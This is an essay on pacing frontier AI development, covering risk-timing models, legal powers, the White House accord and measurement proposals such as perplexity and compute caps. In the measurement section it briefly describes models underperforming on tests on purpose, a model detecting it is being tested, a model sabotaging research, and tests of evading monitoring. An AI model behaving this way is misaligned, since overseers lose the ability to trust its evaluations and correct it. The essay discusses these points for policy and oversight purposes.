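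Delay can also be dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show faster development can lower total risk if standing still is not safe. Suppose the world is passing through a stage with a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, and the step out of it carries a further 5% risk. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is 22%. If development goes twice as fast and the stage lasts 10 years, the total is 14%. But if haste raises the risk of the final step from 5% to 15%, the total is 23%, about the same as at the slower pace. The argument for acceleration therefore depends on the final step being about as safe when people take it quickly.

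In these examples the planner knows the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a society that is still learning about them, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of irreversible damage, and researchers will find out within a year whether it is safe. Waiting that year gives up $9 billion on average and avoids an expected loss of $20 billion. This works only if researchers can find out without anyone using the technology. Gans (2025) found that when people can learn about the harm only through use, this generally favours faster adoption.

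*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its economic model, nobody can reverse the spread of a technology. The company that controls the technology knows at least as much as the regulator, but may gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. The regulator limits how far the technology can spread by each date to what it would choose if it were in charge, and revises that limit as evidence arrives.

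The company may still go more slowly than the limit allows, for example because it has privately learned of a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society is then at least as well off as under the regulator's own plan. This adaptive speed limit therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee, although another rule might do better on average. The proof concerns a single company, so it doesn't cover a rival that ignores the limit.

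### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine after superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then gives people longer lives on average than never launching it if

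(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%.

But people could also launch it later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If more people are dying each year, a higher risk is worth accepting. If safety research is faster, it pays to wait for a lower one. Bostrom calculated these delays:

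| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These delays are probably too short, because the formula simplifies when people die. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year from the start. Only about 0.75% of the world's population actually dies each year, since most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.85%, which allows for some ageing, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about ten years instead of eight months. For a 5% risk falling at that rate, launching at once would still be best.

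The best delay also depends on how future years of life are valued. Discounting later years by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. A much better quality of life after superintelligence shortens the best delays.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up when developers have a system capable of AGI but have not yet released it widely. They can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and then more slowly. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause at that point lasts between zero and 16 months. He often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

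Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly objected that it counts only the welfare of people now alive. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The paper's formula also treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 20% of people, though only the first could end humanity.

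Bostrom answered that he considers this standpoint only one part of ethics, worth working out separately. He added that concern for one's family can be a reason for or against delay, because people with children also have parents who may die soon. One commenter defended the standpoint as close to how most people behave, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not judge human extinction uniquely bad. That is evidence of what people value, but it doesn't show that those values are right.

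### What people would do with the time

In the first row of Bostrom's table, where the risk never falls, waiting is pointless. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 for the same reason. AI models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

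This argument is convincing for experiments on AI models but less so for other preparations. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write safety rules, train inspectors or develop equipment for checking data centres, none of which needed better models. The argument can also justify postponing a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

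We can see at least part of what Anthropic has done with its own delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are following. The company also trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. But nobody has measured how much these steps reduce the risk.

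A government would have to write its rules without this measurement. Gan asked when it could still promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. He again used the 18 months between automated software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts. By the end of that period, the danger from the strongest AI model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. In his scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's compute, so the research would take about 17 months in total.

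Development can last at most 30 months, so both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed. At half the assumed productivity, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and the government would have to allow more danger or more delay.

Gan describes a plan that could keep both promises if safety research is somewhat more productive than the minimum. For up to a year, the company uses all its compute for safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. At the lowest productivity at which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, seven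 and a half months of preparation are enough, and customers lose as little as 4.1%.

A 67-percentage-point fall in risk from a year's delay is about 90 times the reduction needed to break even for people now alive. But the estimated fall depends on an assumed starting risk of 75% and on a productivity value that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Some safety research also requires no delay. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan considered taking compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. This lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%, while customers lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months. We should therefore credit a delay only with the risk it removes beyond what the same company could remove without delaying.

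### Going ahead, slowing down or stopping

Opponents of delay object to its political effects as well as the lives it would lose. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, argued that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. This is a real danger with audits and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionally more. The argument is weaker against a waiting period, which most burdens the company with the best new model.

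A pause could also cause harms that calculations of lives lost to disease leave out. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI development out of public view. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that mattered more.

Others think pacing is much too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h in thick fog, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85. He calculated that if superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, Anthropic's 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He wants the company to stop, even if no other company does. In *Full speed ahead*, he had called the acceleration he saw in Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

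Bostrom's formula is more compatible with Häggström's position than this suggests. If the risk is 99% and there is no progress in safety, the formula implies that it is best never to launch superintelligence. Bostrom and Häggström disagree about what to value, but they may disagree even more about how large the risk is and whether research can reduce it.

Amodei's middle position assumes that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, and that companies can make AI safe if they take enough care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei gives no good reason to believe the second assumption, or to believe that Anthropic would notice in time if that assumption were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country. If so, Amodei objects to stopping mainly because of what rivals would do; if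 not, he must think the benefits of AI justify some of the risk.

Most of these disagreements are about facts: how large the risk is, how quickly safety research reduces it, what rivals would do, and how many lives AI would save. Others concern values, such as whether future people count as much as present ones and whether companies may expose everyone to a danger that most people never accepted. People's interests also differ. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason than young and healthy people to want superintelligence early.

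The break-even table shows when counting future people would change the decision to delay. Suppose AI would prevent every death and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk. Someone who counts only people now alive would then need a year of delay to cut the risk from AI by 0.85 percentage points, while someone who counts trillions of future people would need a cut of 0.10 points. If safety research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, both would accept the first year of delay when that risk is above 8.5%, both would refuse it when the risk is below 1%, and they would disagree in between.

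## Who should set a limit, on what evidence, and how should it end?

People who agree that a delay is worthwhile may still disagree about who should order it. Any AI company is free to slow down on its own. Legal obstacles arise when several companies want to slow down together, or when a government wants to stop a company that would rather continue.

### What companies may agree among themselves

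American competition law treats agreements between rivals to limit output especially harshly, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that anyone who thought competition too dangerous for an industry should take that argument to Congress.

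A pact between AI companies to postpone their next models could fail for the same reason. Shared methods of testing models or reporting accidents carry much less legal risk, because courts weigh the benefits of a common standard against any harm to competition. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restrains all of them. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can approve an agreement between companies on national security grounds, which helps protect them from competition lawsuits. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

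Companies take less legal risk if each announces its own limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for companies to adopt common limits individually. But a company can also drop such a promise on its own. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI has stated in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

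### What governments can order

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader of its proposal objected that no existing statute mentions training runs or limits on capability, so a president would have to stretch a law written for something else. The Defense Production Act lets presidents direct production, but its purpose is to increase production rather than restrict it. A law on economic emergencies gives presidents wide powers over foreign transactions, but in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it did not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges would be sceptical of another new use.

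Presidents have firmer powers over exports, as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. But such an order doesn't forbid Americans from training the next model.

California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law limits training. A state could pass one that does, but Congress could override it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Zvi agrees on frontier safety. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the rules.

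A lasting national limit would therefore probably need an act of Congress. The same reader estimated that this would take four to six years, because an agency often needs one or two years to write a rule after a law passes, and a court can then suspend the rule. Congress could save much of that time by writing the limit into the law itself. It can also act quickly after a shock, as it did when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting about eight months after Enron collapsed.

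According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats in the Congress elected in November 2026. If every Democrat supported a limit, they would still need four Republican senators to end debate. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. This requirement would also limit training until a company complied.

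### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. It also promises to bring in an independent outside auditor and to put a committee of independent board members in charge of the process. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

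The accord does not limit capability, compute or speed. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

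A company that admits auditors voluntarily can also shut them out just when their findings would stop a training run. Zvi writes that companies have not given outside evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter.

### Who would gain?

Some critics suspect that companies propose limits for their own benefit. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's September essay was marketing before Anthropic's share listing, though he chose to take its worries at face value. He thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules that made it more expensive to compete at the frontier would protect both companies.

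Different rules help different companies. A ceiling on capability restrains the leaders first and gives followers time to catch up, while a cap on the share of compute used for research preserves the advantage of whoever owns the most chips. Asking whom a proposal would restrain is therefore more useful than guessing at its author's motives. Commercial pressure is also a reason not to let companies set their own limits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

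A regulator with the power to stop training could abuse that power. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use a subjective judgment about risk to punish a company they disliked, and nobody could prove they were biased. Secrecy makes this problem worse. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the then-confidential voluntary framework under which his government reviews frontier models.

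Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is poor.

### What to measure

The obvious measure, the amount of compute used to train a model, no longer works well. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Recent proposals use other measures.

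| Basis of the limit | How officials would check it | How a company could game it | Officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Test unreleased models | Train a model to do badly on the tests | Moderate, since they choose the tests |
| Share of compute | Audit records of what the chips are doing | Label capability research as safety work | Low |
| Time since training | Compare training dates with records of use | Declare a model finished, then keep improving it | Low, unless they can change the wait |
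| Perplexity | Run the model on text it has not seen | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Low, once they have chosen the text |
| Estimated risk | Give assessors access to the whole company | Mislead or pressure the assessors | High |

Capability is closest to what most people worry about, but officials can measure it only after a company has trained the model. The AI Futures Project suggests using a score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeping some of the tests private. It thinks auditors could expose a model that underperforms on purpose by training it briefly on the same tasks and checking whether its score jumps. Models that recognise tests are also a problem, and Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time.

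A rule that divides compute between safety and capability research needs auditors who can tell the two apart, and much research is both. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that hid capability research there would be using its own compute to help its competitors as well as itself. However, companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group would therefore start by requiring companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the rule worked.

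A waiting period would still require judgment, although it looks simpler because it depends on dates. Companies update models continually, so officials would have to define when training ends. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. One advantage is that the public would probably get each model before the company could use it to build the next, which would give society some warning of what was coming.

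### The argument over perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any particular task. A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is

−(average of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measures this on its own code, which its models have not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and a recent model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

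Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they are much better at monitoring AI. He has given no number for that limit.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, so it misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan compared the scores of several OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

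| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argued that developers could change their training methods, at almost no cost, to get a worse score without weakening the model. He was also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

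Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and that companies' scores are hard to compare, though comparison is possible if companies cooperate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6's score. The two scores can be compared because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

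Kaplan is right that a limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Perplexity is still useful for planning because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies also disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these with resident auditors and a waiting period.

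### Risk assessments or compute caps?

The AI Futures Project has changed its emphasis on this question. In the summer of 2026 it thought the best rule, if officials could run it well, would be a ceiling on the total risk from each company's activities, as estimated by independent assessors. Unlike a compute cap, which treats careful and reckless companies alike, such a rule rewards a company for using safer but less efficient designs, or for withdrawing a model that it catches sabotaging research.

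The group's own example shows how much would depend on the assessors. Suppose three companies each run a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month for 18 months. The total risk is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

If the true figure is 2% a month, the total is 66%. Nobody can reliably tell these two levels of risk apart.

By November the group was arguing against a popular version of the idea, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objected that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He thought auditors would probably approve dangerous models because there would be so much pressure to continue. He also compared the rule to braking only near the edge of a cliff, with brakes that might work more slowly than the driver expects.

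Some of these objections apply less to the group's original proposal, which covered a company's whole operation and not only its deployments. But both lack a reliable method, which makes a compute cap the better choice for now. A cap does not rule out the other approach, since Lifland also supports giving the government power to block a particular model.

### How a limit should end

A limit can end on a fixed date, when developers meet a condition, or in steps. A limit with an expiry date ends unless legislators extend it, while a conditional limit continues until someone decides that developers have met the condition. A divided legislature will most likely do nothing, so whether the limit ends or continues by default may matter more than its length.

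People fear that laws with expiry dates will lapse or be made permanent, and both have happened. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put an expiry date on 16 new surveillance powers, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers be required to show that they can monitor their models before passing the first threshold. Pachocki's example was a successor to the current monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. If nobody invents one, the limit could last indefinitely, and pressure to declare the condition met would grow. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide whether it had been met. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though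 outside testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe.

Lifting a limit in steps would reduce the jump from an overhang. Suppose a cap limits research to 15% of a company's compute. Ending it overnight would let a company that previously devoted 64% of its compute to research multiply its research compute 4.3-fold. If officials instead raised the cap by a quarter of its current level every three months, the same change would take 21 months, and officials could stop at any step if something went wrong.

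A long pause makes this harder. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments would decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a project that broke the rules could use all the banned techniques and accumulated chips at once, and might reach superintelligence within a week. More companies and countries would become able to do this as the pause continued.

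### What the public wants

Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is moving too quickly and 2% think it is moving too slowly. According to Rodriguez, concern about the speed crosses party lines. These figures don't show what people would give up to slow AI down.

Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. These figures match a 2025 Gallup survey about rules for "AI safety and data security". Only 9% chose the alternative, which was to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Someone who cared mainly about privacy could have given the majority answer, so the survey is weak evidence about support for a limit on training.

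Even overwhelming public support does not guarantee a law. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Opinion matters more when people vote on the issue directly, as they did on data centres in November, or when it determines which candidates they vote for. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans. That could be enough to get modest rules through Congress, but probably not a limit that Trump would veto.

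### Preparing without restricting

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools to slow AI, not for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan favour the same approach in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They are unsure how serious the risks of automated AI research will be, so they recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one.

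The AI Futures Project proposes starting with trials. Companies would devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research, and the government would choose auditors and decide what they may see before it needs them. The reader who doubted the government's legal powers wanted to draft a bill first, because that takes longest. If an enforceable rule takes four to six years, work that began in 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032. By then, AI will probably have automated software engineering, according to the AI Futures Project's median forecasts.

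Preparation can also become a reason to keep waiting. The AI Futures Project points out that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a dangerous milestone, it may have passed the next one. Some of the project's members think slowing AI sharply now would clearly be good, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. They all want to begin a moderate trial slowdown immediately, partly so that officials and companies can learn how to carry one out.
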